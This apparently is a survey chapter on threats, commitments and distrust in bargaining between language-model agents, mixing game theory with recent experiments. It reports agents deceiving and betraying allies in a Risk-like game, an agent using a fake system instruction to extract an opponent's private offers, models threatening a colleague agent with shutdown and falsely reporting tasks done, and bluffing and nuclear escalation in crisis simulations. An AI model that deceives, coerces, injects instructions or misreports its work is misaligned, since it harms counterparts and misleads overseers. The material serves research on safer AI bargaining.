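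In a second replay, the researchers varied the partner's last action and the latest message, which was about either mutual benefit or putting oneself first. In all four models, the effect of the message depended on what the partner had just done. A listener who checks words against actions would show this pattern. But the researchers measured only how likely the agent was to switch actions, so the result doesn't show which messages the models treated as credible.

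### Words alongside binding offers

Bargainers can also communicate through their formal offers. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the buyer knows whether to expect high demand (about 80 units) or low demand (about 40), while the seller thinks the two are equally likely. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment. The agents could write messages alongside their offers in 2,160 negotiations, and could send only numbers in another 2,160.

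Removing the words changed how the buyer and seller divided the surplus, but the direction depended on the model. When GPT-5-mini bargained with itself, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. With Google's Gemini-3-Flash and Gemini-3-Pro, the seller's share rose. Opposite shifts can cancel out in an average over all models, so a small average change would not mean that the words had no effect.

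The main differences between providers can arise without language, since they remained when agents exchanged only numerical offers. Buyers still did best on average with Alibaba's Qwen models and worst with OpenAI's.

The buyers' messages might have shifted the price through persuasion or politeness rather than by revealing the buyers' demand. The sending test would check whether high-demand and low-demand buyers write different messages, after accounting for differences in their offers, since offers alone can reveal demand. In the researchers' benchmark equilibrium for when the buyer goes first, the two types of buyer make different offers, so the seller can tell which type it is facing.

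Binding offers may also explain why the supply-chain agents could manage without talking while Yao and colleagues' agents couldn't. A supply-chain agent can see a proposed contract and reject it. Yao and colleagues' agents shared a stock and had to buy at the same time, so talking beforehand was their only way to avoid a clash.

### Deals among rivals

Talk can also help an agent at the expense of others. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a board game based on *Risk*, in which four players fight over territories. Each player has a secret objective and can see only its own territories and those next to them. Players can negotiate in private, share what they know, promise troops or agree not to attack. The rules don't enforce these deals, and only one player can win.

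Agents from six models won 22.2% of their games on average. When the researchers barred one agent from negotiating while its rivals still could, its win rate fell to 12.3%. This shows that being excluded from negotiation hurts an agent, but it doesn't show that talking makes the players better off as a group, because each extra win for one player is a loss for another. An agent that can't negotiate also can't talk its rivals out of allying against it.

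An agent also won more often when the researchers told it to use deception when necessary to convince the others that helping it was in their own interest. Its win rate rose to 32.7%, and the share of negotiations in which it deceived someone rose from 21.1% to 83.0%, as judged by a language model that could read its private reasons. In one game, a player hid from an ally that their objectives conflicted. After the ally later betrayed it, the player pretended to forgive the ally, accepted its troops, and finally attacked it to win.

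These results suggest that the other agents acted on messages they should have doubted. But a prompt to negotiate more aggressively and a prompt to seek more troops from opponents each raised the win rate to 30.9%, nearly as much as the prompt to deceive did. Part of the gain from the deception prompt may therefore have come from bargaining harder or breaking more deals rather than from false statements that the others believed.

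Ordinary agents kept 70.6% of their agreements, and the agent told to deceive kept 62.2%. These rates don't measure how informative the promises were. A player can easily keep a promise not to attack a territory it has no use for, but it probably wouldn't have attacked anyway. A promise passes the sending test only if players who make it are more likely to take the promised action than players in the same position who don't make it.

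### Information that an agent has but doesn't use

A buyer that doesn't react to a claim may disbelieve it, or may believe it and fail to use it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) studied how agents use information they have no reason to doubt. Agents running on Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour and warranty. In some conditions, the prompt gave the buyer, the seller or both a true ranked list of the other side's priorities. Each condition had 100 negotiations.

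Sellers got slightly worse deals when only they knew what the other side cared about, though this knowledge should have let them charge more. On a scale from 0 for a deal no better than walking away to 1 for the ideal deal, sellers averaged 0.45 when neither side knew what the other cared about and 0.40 when only the seller did. The buyers' average rose from 0.65 to 0.72. Informed buyers did only slightly better than uninformed ones. Miceli-Barone and colleagues likewise found that knowing the other side's reservation price didn't win an agent the larger share.

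The agents had understood the list, since by the middle of the talks they had usually identified the other side's priorities correctly in their written reasoning. They often moved towards what they thought the other side wanted without getting anything important in return. Overall, when the two sides preferred different versions of a feature such as the interior, buyers got their choice in 63 to 91% of cases, depending on the feature. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior didn't get a noticeably higher price for it.

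Agents without the list also identified some of the other side's priorities, which suggests that they picked up information from the conversation. But they may have guessed some of these priorities by common sense, since every buyer in the study wanted a lower price.

Final prices depended strongly on the first price that either side named and only weakly on how much the agents cared about price. This complicates the receiving test, because a buyer that bids more after reading "I can't go below $1.80" may believe the claim or may be influenced by the number alone. An experimenter could check by putting the same number in an irrelevant sentence, such as "our shop is 1.80 miles from the station". The higher bids would be evidence of belief only if the claim raised them more than the irrelevant sentence did.

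### Plans, limits and distrust

The large benefits of talk in some of these experiments are consistent with its failure in others, because an announced purchase in Yao and colleagues' game can be self-signalling, while a seller's stated reservation price is not when the two sides are haggling over a single price. An agent that coordinates well through talk may therefore still have no credible way to state its reservation price. None of these experiments separately tests whether a buyer believes such a claim.

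None of the experiments described here gave agents a prior belief that their partners were likely to lie. The rules given to every player in *Cooperate to Compete* stated that deals were non-binding, but players who faced the deceptive agent got no specific warning about it. An extension in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* varies the seller's belief about the chance of high demand (30%, 50% or 70%), but this belief concerns the buyer's business rather than the buyer's honesty.

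Cao and colleagues studied a situation closer to distrust by training one agent with a community of ten partners, some selfish and some prosocial. In some versions, name tags let the agent learn which partner it was facing. For a selfish agent that moved first and saw only proposals, name tags raised its reward from 81% to 96% of the highest it could get from a lone prosocial partner. It had apparently learned which partner it could exploit. The researchers tested it only against prosocial partners, so the result doesn't show how it treated partners it had reason to distrust.

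Prosocial agents in these communities developed a working language in only one version, the one where half of the partners were prosocial and no agent had a name tag. Cao and colleagues suspect that agents with name tags never learned to use messages because they could already tell friend from rival.

To test the effect of distrust, researchers could repeat the message swaps with buyers who expect different rates of lying. The theory predicts that a seller's stated limit will move a distrustful buyer's bid less than a trusting buyer's. An announcement such as "I'll take six" should keep most of its effect, because the speaker would lose by misleading the listener. But an agent that expects its partner to forget or abandon agreements, as some of Yao and colleagues' agents did, would have reason to discount the announcement too.

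## Threats and ultimatums

An announcement such as "I'll take six" can be credible because the speaker wants to do what it announced. Threats are harder to believe because the speaker usually hopes not to have to carry them out.

Threats are easy to confuse with other statements that put pressure on the other side. Suppose a rice seller wants $1.60:

| Kind of statement | Example | What happens if the buyer refuses |
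|---|---|---|
| Statement of an alternative | "Another customer has offered me $1.60." | The seller sells to the other customer. |
| Warning | "The harvest was poor, so rice will cost more next week." | The price rises whatever the seller does. |
| Ultimatum | "$1.60 is my final offer. If you refuse, we're done." | The seller ends the talks. |
| Threat | "Pay $1.60, or I'll tell every shop in town that you don't pay your bills." | The seller harms the buyer. |

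A buyer who refuses an ultimatum is left at the disagreement point, free to buy elsewhere on the usual terms, while a buyer who refuses a threat would end up worse off than if buyer and seller had never met. Nash's bargaining model leaves out threats of this kind.

The same words can be a warning or a threat, depending on whether the speaker decides the consequence. "You'll be shut down if this isn't finished" is a warning from a colleague, but a threat from the manager who makes that decision.

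### Why a costly threat is hard to believe

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) use the example of Alice, who wants Bob to leave the local market. She threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business if he stays. Suppose the local market is worth $300 to Bob and the advertisements would cost him $500 in sales at his shops elsewhere.

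Whether Bob should believe Alice depends on what she would do if he refused. She could then spend $100 on the advertisements or keep the money. The advertisements could no longer change his decision, so if she cares only about money and won't deal with him again, she would keep it. Bob can work this out in advance, so he stays. The same reasoning shows why a seller shouldn't believe a buyer's empty vow to refuse any price above $1.50.

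Now suppose that before she speaks to Bob, Alice pays an agency $100 to run the advertisements unless he leaves by Friday, in which case she gets a refund. She can't cancel the order. Bob will now lose $300 if he leaves and $500 if he stays, so he leaves, and Alice gets her money back. She gained by giving up her freedom to back down. This is a *commitment*, a step that penalizes going back on a stated course or makes it impossible.

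According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that strength alone doesn't make a threat credible. The threatener also has to communicate its resolve and limit its own future options.

A commitment helps only if the other side learns of it in time and can still give in. If Bob had already signed a lease with a $1,000 penalty for leaving, Alice's order would just cost her $100.

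Alice can also make her threat credible in other ways. If she expects to threaten twenty more shops, running the advertisements once may be worth $100 to her because the other shops will then believe her. She could also seem reckless enough to act against her own interest. Bob should leave if he thinks she is more than 60% likely to carry out the threat (0.6 × $500 = $300).

An ultimatum can often be believed without a commitment to carry it out. For example, a seller with another customer waiting at $1.60 loses nothing by ending the talks over a lower offer. But if the seller has no other customer, walking away means losing the sale, and a buyer who knows this can hold out for a better price.

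### How distrust changes the value of a threat

Distrust can give a bargainer a reason to threaten. If staying is worth $300 to Bob and his departure is worth $600 to Alice, she could offer to pay him $400 after he leaves. If he trusts her, both gain. But if he thinks she is less than 75% likely to pay, he should refuse, because the expected payment is less than the $300 he would give up. Alice may then threaten him instead, since a threat doesn't require him to believe that she will pay.

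But a threat also contains a promise, that the speaker will do no harm if the listener complies. Let c be the chance that Bob thinks Alice will run the advertisements if he stays, and d the chance that she will run them even if he leaves. Leaving costs him $300 and reduces his expected loss from the advertisements by $500 × (c − d), so he should leave only if

c − d > 0.6.

If Bob thinks that c is 0.9 and d is 0.5, he should stay. He expects her to carry out the threat, but he also thinks that giving in won't protect him.

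The effect therefore depends on what Bob distrusts. If he thinks Alice is bluffing, c is low and he ignores the threat. If he thinks she is stubborn and vindictive, c is high and he may give in. If he thinks she breaks her word, d rises and giving in becomes less attractive.

The experiment proposed earlier, in which buyers read different figures for sellers' past conduct, could separate these effects if some buyers read how often sellers had punished those who gave in. None of the experiments below does this. They show how learned agents use pressure and what results from it, but not whether distrust is the cause.

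### When toughness pays

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write prompts for negotiating agents (*Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025). All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and each negotiated with every other agent. They bargained over the price of a chair, and over several terms in a rental agreement and a job offer. The preprint reports about 120,000 negotiations. *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), MIT Sloan's press release on the version published in the journal *PNAS*, gives the total as over 180,000.

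GPT-4.5 rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and sympathy) and separately for dominance (assertiveness and competitiveness). Agents with warmer prompts reached deals more often. When there were several terms to settle, they also earned more for themselves, and the two sides earned more in total. The warmer agents earned more because fewer of their negotiations broke down. When they did reach a deal, they earned less from it than colder agents did.

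Dominant agents, by contrast, got more for themselves when they reached a deal, but the deal created less value for the two sides together. Dominance had no reliable effect on how often they reached a deal.

One agent, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to "secure the best deal for yourself using ruthless tactics". According to MIT Sloan, other agents routinely walked away from it, and it struggled to claim value because so many of its talks failed. Another, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to put rapport above everything else, but also to use what it learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal. It did well at both building rapport and claiming value. An agent can therefore be dominant without being ruthless, by pressing hard for a good price while remaining friendly.

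The agent that claimed the most value relied on a message disguised as a system instruction. In it, the agent asked its opponent to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one, and said that the agent itself would not see the answers. Once it had this information, it responded to worse offers by asking, "how am I supposed to do that?" The other agents rated their experience with it among the worst in the competition.

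These results are only indirect evidence about threats, because the ratings describe the prompts, and a prompt can score high for dominance without leading to any threats. The prompts also differed in many ways besides warmth, such as how much preparation they required, so their writers' skill may explain some of the advantage. Finally, if ruthless agents reach deals only with opponents who tolerate bad terms, their deals will look profitable partly because the comparison among completed deals leaves out the talks that failed.

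Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, found a case in which aggressive offers did benefit those who made them. Players in groups of three traded coloured chips that each valued differently, and each had three turns to propose a trade. The researchers compared 216 people with agents running on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with *Bayesian agents*, programs with hand-written rules that estimate the other players' values from the trades they accept and reject. Each group contained only one kind of player.

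The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and other players often refused. The Bayesian agents still captured 74 to 80% of the possible gains. People and GPT-4o captured 54 to 69%, and Gemini captured 42 to 45%. The language models tended to offer generous trades, which other models usually accepted.

Having a proposal refused did a player much less harm here than in the MIT competition. The player lost a turn but could propose again later, whereas an agent in the competition could end the talks by walking away. The Bayesian agents also accepted any trade that brought them an immediate gain, so they never punished greed as people might have. The two language models date from May 2024, and their generosity may not carry over to current models. Players couldn't write messages, so the study shows the effect of aggressive offers but not of verbal threats.

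### Threatening a colleague who refuses

A language model may threaten another agent without being told to. *Coercion and Deception in AI-to-AI Management* (Woodward, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called Manager Coercion Bench, in which a model works in a fictional office and needs a simple piece of work, such as a tidied data file, from another agent, Atlas. Atlas always politely refuses. The model can send Atlas another message, report that the task is complete, or report failure. The researchers rate the pressure in each message on a nine-step scale that starts with mild tactics such as reframing the request and ends with threats to Atlas's existence.

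In the basic version, the model was a coordinator with no stated authority over Atlas, and it chose for itself which level of pressure on the scale to use. Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro threatened Atlas's existence in 89 of 120 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 normally went no further than reframing the task, and made one such threat in 60 conversations, in a later repeat of the test.

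The researchers then hid the scale, had a separate model judge the messages, and varied the role they gave the model. With the same four non-Anthropic models, the results were:

| Role | Conversations with a threat to Atlas's existence |
|---|---|
| Peer coordinator | 109 of 240 (45%) |
| Manager | 166 of 240 (69%) |

The rise appeared in all ten office tasks and in every model except Gemini, which already made threats in most conversations when it was cast as a peer. One explanation is that a manager's threats are more credible, because a manager can more plausibly have a subordinate shut down. But the models may just have imitated how they expect managers to talk. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, because Atlas refuses whatever the model writes.

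Some of these threats may be warnings. In the scenario, Atlas will be decommissioned if it fails to do the work. A coordinator that tells Atlas this may be reporting the company's policy accurately, though it can still use the fact to apply pressure. To tell a threat from a warning, a judge would need to check whether the speaker claimed that it would itself cause the shutdown.

Even when their colleague Atlas cited a genuine scheduling conflict, Gemini and DeepSeek threatened its existence in every conversation, while Grok and GPT-5.2 were somewhat more restrained. Grok and Gemini showed no more restraint when Atlas was a copy of the same model. But all six models stopped threatening its existence when the researchers added an instruction not to coerce.

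DeepSeek threatened Atlas with shutdown in nearly every conversation, then often went back to polite requests. An opponent who saw this would learn to ignore its next threat. But a model that threatens readily doesn't necessarily lie about the result. DeepSeek never claimed that the work was done when it wasn't. Grok and Gemini made that false claim in about two thirds of conversations when they had no easy way to report failure, but almost never when they had one.

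The researchers designed the benchmark to provoke threats, so it doesn't measure how common they are in ordinary use. They also didn't test whether a model would carry out a threat. The evidence on distrust is even weaker, because Atlas refuses openly and gives the model no reason to suspect it of lying. The model also can't negotiate, because nothing it can offer would change Atlas's answer.

### Threats between simulated nuclear powers

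Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear states in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both leaders publicly announced an action and chose one to carry out from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The chosen action didn't have to match the announcement.

The models' actions matched their announcements about 70% of the time overall. The figure was between 72 and 75% for Claude and GPT-5.2 but only 50% for Gemini. Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time for low-level actions, but once it moved to nuclear actions, it usually did something more aggressive than it had announced.

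An opponent who noticed this pattern could have treated Claude's announcements as the least it would do. Payne found that opponents failed to adapt, although their prompts included the record of past announcements and actions.

Bluffing can also make an opponent underestimate a later attack. In one simulated crisis with a deadline, GPT-5.2 announced a sharp escalation but did very little. On the next and final turn, Gemini cited this gap between GPT-5.2's words and actions and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, which a random accident then turned into all-out war.

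Nuclear pressure rarely made opponents retreat. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level moves, a category that includes alerts and posturing as well as strikes, and after 18% of the moves at or above the level of battlefield nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The few threats that worked came from leaders who had already shown that they would follow through.

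The rules of the game help to explain why opponents rarely retreated. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a side that lost enough territory lost the game. Backing down therefore brought a side closer to losing, even when the threat was credible. One side's gain was the other's loss, unlike in a sale, where both sides can gain from a compromise. The 25% figure also needs to be compared with similar situations in which nobody made a nuclear move, since opponents might have retreated just as rarely there.

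The simulation's timing limits what it can show about announcements. Both leaders acted at the same time, and each saw the other's announcement only after choosing its own action. So an announcement could affect the opponent's later moves, but it couldn't persuade the opponent to back down before the speaker acted.

Payne also argues that credibility can speed up conflict. When Claude played against itself, both sides rated each other as highly credible, used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and finished the game by the seventh. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as highly credible, and their game lasted all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. With only one game for each pair, a safer conclusion is that the effect of credibility depends on what the other side expects the speaker to do. In crises without a deadline, opponents expected GPT-5.2 to show restraint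 and took advantage of it.

Every game involved distrust. One leader's briefing described an erratic opponent with a dangerously high tolerance for risk, and the other's described an imperialist power obsessed with its image. Because no leader received a reassuring briefing, the simulation doesn't show how much of the escalation came from distrust. One leader's own role description also called it unpredictable, which may have encouraged some of the reckless play.

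### When both sides commit

Commitment makes a threat credible, but it becomes dangerous if both sides use it. Suppose the rice buyer and seller can each commit to taking no less than 70 cents of the $1.00 surplus. The first number in each cell is the seller's gain in cents, and the second is the buyer's:

| | Buyer stays flexible | Buyer commits |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller stays flexible** | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
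| **Seller commits** | 70, 30 | 0, 0 |

If the seller knows that the buyer will stay flexible, it should commit. If it knows that the buyer will commit, it should stay flexible and take 30 cents. If it doesn't know, and puts probability q on the buyer committing, it does better by committing as long as

70(1 − q) > 50(1 − q) + 30q,

which means that q is below 0.4. If each side commits 40% of the time, neither can do better by changing its own plan, and the talks fail 16% of the time. If both wrongly think that the other is unlikely to commit, both commit and there is no deal at all.

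Distrust can again make a seller more or less flexible, depending on what the seller suspects. A seller who thinks buyers are stubborn expects a high q and has a reason to stay flexible. One who thinks buyers only pretend to commit will act as if q were low, and will reach an impasse with any buyer whose commitment is real.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a more general version of this problem for advanced AI agents, which may be able to make commitments that people can't. For example, developers might train an agent to follow a rule and give the other side tools to verify that it does.

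The model has two phases. In the first, each agent can commit to limits on how it will bargain, prepare by thinking or by improving its ability to commit, or open and close channels for learning of the other's commitments. This phase ends when each agent knows the single procedure, or *program*, that the other will follow. In the second phase, the programs set each agent's demand and what it will do if the talks fail. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource accordingly. If they are incompatible, as when one agent has locked in a demand for 50% and the other for 70%, both agents carry out their fallback plans, which may mean leaving the resource alone or fighting over it.

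A program can respond to the other side's program, and such conditional commitments can avoid some conflicts but not all of them. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept. Otherwise, it accepts no less than half and fights if they disagree. It would take everything from a program that always yields, but it would end up fighting one that insists on 70% whatever happens.

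An agent may also choose not to learn about the other's commitments. Bob gains by committing early to a high demand only if Alice finds out in time to yield. If Alice avoids learning of his commitment until she has made her own, Bob has less reason to commit early. But Bob can do the same, and then each may commit without knowing what the other has done.

In DiGiovanni's model, agents may misjudge each other's likely commitments and may not settle into an equilibrium. This makes it better suited to distrust than a model in which both sides' expectations are right. But every commitment in it is fully credible and there is no private information, which leaves out the main reasons a bargainer might doubt a threat. DiGiovanni acknowledges that real agents will face both imperfect credibility and private information, but doesn't expect these to change which measures against conflict are most promising.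 That judgement is theoretical so far, and the model makes no numerical predictions that could test it. The model also covers only two agents at a time, so an agent can't gain by building a reputation with others.

### Redirecting threats with surrogate goals

Giving an agent a *surrogate goal* may reduce the damage when others carry out threats against it. A surrogate goal is an extra goal, added so that others will threaten it instead of something that matters. In the example of Alice and Bob, Bob instructs his AI agent to treat Alice burning $100 of her own money as being just as bad as $100 of hostile advertising. Alice can then threaten to burn the money. This threat costs her the same as the advertising threat and is just as likely to work on the agent, but if the agent refuses and she carries it out, Bob loses nothing.

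Suppose the agent gives in 60% of the time and Alice always carries out her threat when it refuses. Without a surrogate goal, Bob loses an average of $180 from giving in (0.6 × $300) and $200 from the advertisements (0.4 × $500). If the agent has a surrogate goal and Alice switches to burning money, Bob loses only the $180, and Alice does as well as before. A policy of never giving in would protect Bob's place in the market if Alice believed it, but would expose him to the advertisements if she didn't.

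Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help, each with an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. The models were meant to give in to the money-burning threat exactly as often as they originally gave in to the ordinary one, and to behave as before in every other situation.

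In early tests, some models never gave in to threats, while others, including strong ones, gave in to pointless threats as often as to harmful ones. The researchers had to add instructions to make the models' responses varied and sensible enough to test. An agent that gives in to pointless threats is easy to exploit, since a threatener doesn't have to find something the agent cares about.

They compared several methods:

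- **A prompt** that explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning**, which trained the model on examples so that it would respond to both kinds of threat in the same way.
- **A three-step procedure.** The model first checked whether a message contained a threat to burn money. If so, it rewrote the message as the equivalent ordinary threat in a separate conversation, then responded to the rewritten version in another. In one variant, the researchers also trained the model to do the rewriting.

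Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, followed closely by the three-step procedure, while the prompt did much worse. The separate conversations matter because a model told that the threat is only to burn money may infer that refusing would do no real harm.

The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. On 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. The prompt changed them by a little over 5 points if the model could reason step by step and by more than 10 if it couldn't.

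The tests used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now old. The researchers could compare the two best methods directly only on GPT-3.5, the one model they fine-tuned. On that model, the three-step procedure produced usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios because the model often refused to rewrite the threat. The models also could only give in or refuse, while a real target could respond to hostile advertising with advertisements of its own. It is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

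No agent in the tests played Alice, so the tests don't show whether a threatener would switch to threatening the surrogate goal. If both kinds of threat are equally likely to succeed, she has no particular reason to switch. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest giving her a reason by making Bob's agent less likely to give in to ordinary threats. But if she doesn't notice or understand the surrogate goal, the agent would refuse more of her ordinary threats, and she might carry them out.

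Surrogate goals could also make threats more common. Running false advertisements can lead to a lawsuit or a bad reputation, while burning one's own money is usually less risky. If the surrogate threat is less risky, people who would never have made the original threat might try it. To prevent this, the surrogate threat would have to match the original in its legal and social consequences as well as its financial cost.

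When bargainers distrust each other, the greatest difficulty is convincing Alice that the agent really cares about the money. She knows that Bob would lose nothing if she burned it, and that he could gain by only pretending to give his agent a surrogate goal and telling it to refuse. If she suspects this, she will go back to threatening him with the advertisements. Bob therefore needs a way to prove to her how his agent will respond, instead of just telling her.

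## Speed of settlement, delay and breakdown

A bargainer that can't tell whether the other side means what it says can wait to find out. But waiting reduces what a bargainer gains from a deal, and in Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, where the parties know all about each other, they agree immediately. Uncertainty about the other side is a likely reason when bargaining takes longer. Distrust can slow bargaining or speed it up, depending on what the parties suspect.

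### Waiting for a stubborn opponent

In a model that Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul published in 2000, each party may be a stubborn type that makes one demand and never lowers it. Everyone else is flexible but can pretend to be stubborn. Suppose the rice seller and buyer each demand 60 cents of the $1.00 surplus. Whoever gives in first gets 40 cents, and the other gets 60. A deal loses value at a rate of 10% a day.

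A flexible buyer could have 40 cents now, so waiting costs it about 4 cents a day. If the seller gives in first, the buyer gains an extra 20 cents. Waiting is therefore exactly worth its cost if the seller gives in at a rate of 4/20, or 0.2 a day. If the seller gave in more slowly, the buyer would yield immediately, and if it gave in faster, the buyer would hold out. The same reasoning applies to the seller. In general, when both sides demand a share a (more than half) and have a discount rate r, each gives in at the rate

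λ = r(1 − a) / (2a − 1).

The chance that a party is still holding out on day t is e^(−λt). Stubborn parties never give in, so this chance can't fall below z, the probability that a party is stubborn. Once it reaches z, only stubborn parties are left. That happens on day

T = −ln(z) / λ.

With λ at 0.2 a day, the results for different levels of suspicion are:

| Chance that each side is stubborn (z) | Last day on which a flexible party gives in | Average day of a deal | Chance of no deal |
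|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23.0 | 2.5 | 0.01% |
| 10% | 11.5 | 2.4 | 1% |
| 50% | 3.5 | 1.3 | 25% |

When each side has more reason to suspect that the other is stubborn, the contest is shorter, because a party that already seems likely to be stubborn doesn't have to hold out for long to convince the other. But talks fail whenever both sides really are stubborn, so failure becomes more likely. If each side is stubborn with probability z, talks fail with probability z². As z rises from 1% to 10%, the longest possible contest halves, but the average deal comes at nearly the same time, so an experiment that recorded only the average would probably not show the change.

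A flexible party can expect only 40 cents whether z is 1% or 50%, the same as if it had given in on the first day. Two flexible parties who recognised each other could have taken 50 cents each without delay, so even a small doubt costs each of them 10 cents on average.

Suspicion has a stronger effect when it falls more heavily on one side. Suppose the seller is 10% likely to be stubborn and the buyer only 1%. The buyer would have to hold out for 23 days to convince the seller that it is stubborn, while the seller would need only 11.5 days to convince the buyer. In equilibrium, the buyer gives in at the start with 90% probability. If it doesn't, the probability that it is stubborn rises to 10%, the same as the seller's, and the contest continues on equal terms. So the seller's reputation for stubbornness usually produces an immediate deal, and it raises a flexible seller's expected gain from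 40 to 58 cents.

These results assume that both sides know z and that stubborn types repeat one demand. With slightly more complicated stubborn types, delays of any length can occur in equilibrium.

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer, 2015) tested the model in a laboratory game and found that people behave roughly as it predicts. Subjects copied the stubborn types the researchers had introduced, made aggressive demands too often, and held out longer than the theory predicts before reaching a deal.

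If one side has an alternative to the deal, the other may have no reason to pretend to be stubborn. A buyer that could get 45 cents elsewhere would leave a seller it thought was stubborn rather than settle for 40. A flexible seller would therefore only drive the buyer away by pretending, so it does better to compromise at once. *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types* (Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen, 2022) tested this prediction with people. Outside options reduced imitation and brought timely agreements, but only if the subjects shared a belief about which demands counted as obstinate. The subjects also took their outside options too often. The need for shared beliefs could matter for learned agents from different developers, since one agent may read a demand for 60% as an opening bid and another as a refusal to bargain.

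### Waiting as a test of honesty

Suspicion of lying works differently, because waiting can reveal whether a claim is true. Suppose a seller says its reservation price is $1.80. The buyer would pay up to $2.00 and thinks the seller's true figure is either $1.80 or $1.00. Both have a discount factor of 0.9 per round.

The buyer can offer $1.72 now and, if the seller refuses, $1.80 in the next round. A seller with a reservation price of $1.00 gains 72 cents by accepting now. Waiting a round would gain it 80 cents, which is also worth 72 cents today, so it has no reason to refuse. A seller with a reservation price of $1.80 has to refuse $1.72, and refusing proves that it told the truth about its price.

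With the two-step plan, the buyer gains 28 cents if the seller is lying. If the seller is honest, the buyer gains 20 cents one round later, which is worth 18 cents today. Paying $1.80 immediately would gain it 20 cents in either case. The two-step plan is therefore better if the buyer thinks the claim is more than 20% likely to be false, so distrust can delay a deal with an honest seller that a trusting buyer would close at once.

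Distrust of the seller's honesty adds a delay in this example, while one-sided suspicion of stubbornness removes one. Fear of default may do neither, because another week of haggling doesn't show the buyer whether the seller will ship. A buyer with this fear has more reason to break off the talks or insist on paying on delivery.

### Language models and Rubinstein's prediction

*LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, Google Research, 2024) is an early test of whether language models bargain as the theory predicts. Two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra took turns making offers, with the seller going first. They could send only a price and stock replies such as "reject: price too low". The prompt described each agent as either patient, or busy and keen to close quickly.

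In one part of the study, both agents knew the seller's cost and the buyer's value. In that case, Rubinstein's formula predicts that the seller's share depends on the agents' patience and not on the size of the surplus. The researchers fixed the cost at $1,000 and raised the value in steps from $1,000 to $2,900. Once the value reached $2,000, the seller's share stayed roughly constant, at about 78% for impatient agents and 63% for patient ones. The theory also predicts that the opener has a larger advantage when both sides are impatient.

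This support is weaker than it may seem, because the researchers never gave the agents a discount factor. They calculated the factor from the average price, getting about 0.28 for impatient agents and 0.59 for patient ones. Since this factor was the formula's only free number, the formula was almost certain to match the price. A constant share could also come from a simple habit, such as opening high and conceding in proportion. Taken literally, 0.59 means that a "patient" agent would give up 41% of a deal's value to get it one round sooner, although nothing in the experiment penalized waiting. *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the supply-chain study, provides a cleaner test because it sets patience in advance.

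When both agents were impatient, the seller's share was 78% if both knew both figures and about 50% if only the buyer did. The buyer's knowledge was the same in both cases, so the drop came from the seller not knowing the buyer's value.

Deng and colleagues also ran 1,000 negotiations in which neither agent knew the other's cost or value. When a worthwhile deal existed, the agents found one about 92% of the time. One negotiation failed without any lie. The seller's cost was $1,000 and the buyer's value was $1,100, but the seller turned down $1,050 and asked for $1,200, and the buyer ended the conversation. Each agent's prompt had described the other as strategic and aggressive, which may have encouraged both to hold out, but no group received a friendlier description for comparison.

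Later evidence fits the theory less well. *LLM Rationalis?*, by Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, compared people with four language models, including in six scenarios where one side had more power. People adapted to the situation, while the models made offers at the extremes of the possible range whatever their leverage. More capable models did no better. If an agent's concessions don't respond to its bargaining position, we can infer little about its beliefs from how quickly it settles.

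### Spotting a saboteur without reaching a deal

Distrust can also be accurate and still fail to bring agreement, a problem Sarker and colleagues call the *trust-agreement gap*. In their experiments, five agents, one of them a saboteur, negotiated over public projects. They had to choose one of four options on each of five issues, such as workforce terms and noise controls. The agents took turns proposing a complete package for a vote, and the talks failed if there was no deal after 15 rounds. Each honest agent had a private score for every package and a minimum score it needed. At least seven of the 1,024 possible packages met every honest agent's minimum, so the four honest agents could always have made a deal without the saboteur.

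The saboteur had to look cooperative. It was told in its prompt that rejecting a package changes nothing when the package is going to fail anyway, so it could do this by voting with the majority in those rounds.

The other agents recognised the saboteur quickly. In the main version of the experiment, honest agents gave it the lowest trust score of all their partners in at least 82% of assessments by the fifth negotiation, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

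The agents chose their own criteria for trust. Some groups saw only the trust scores, while others also got guidance on how to use them in proposals and votes. The table shows how often the agents then reached a deal, with the average number of rounds it took in brackets.

| Honest agents | No trust scores | Scores only | Scores and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast, two hard bargainers | 41.5% (12.4) | 46.5% (12.9) | 53.5% (10.6) |
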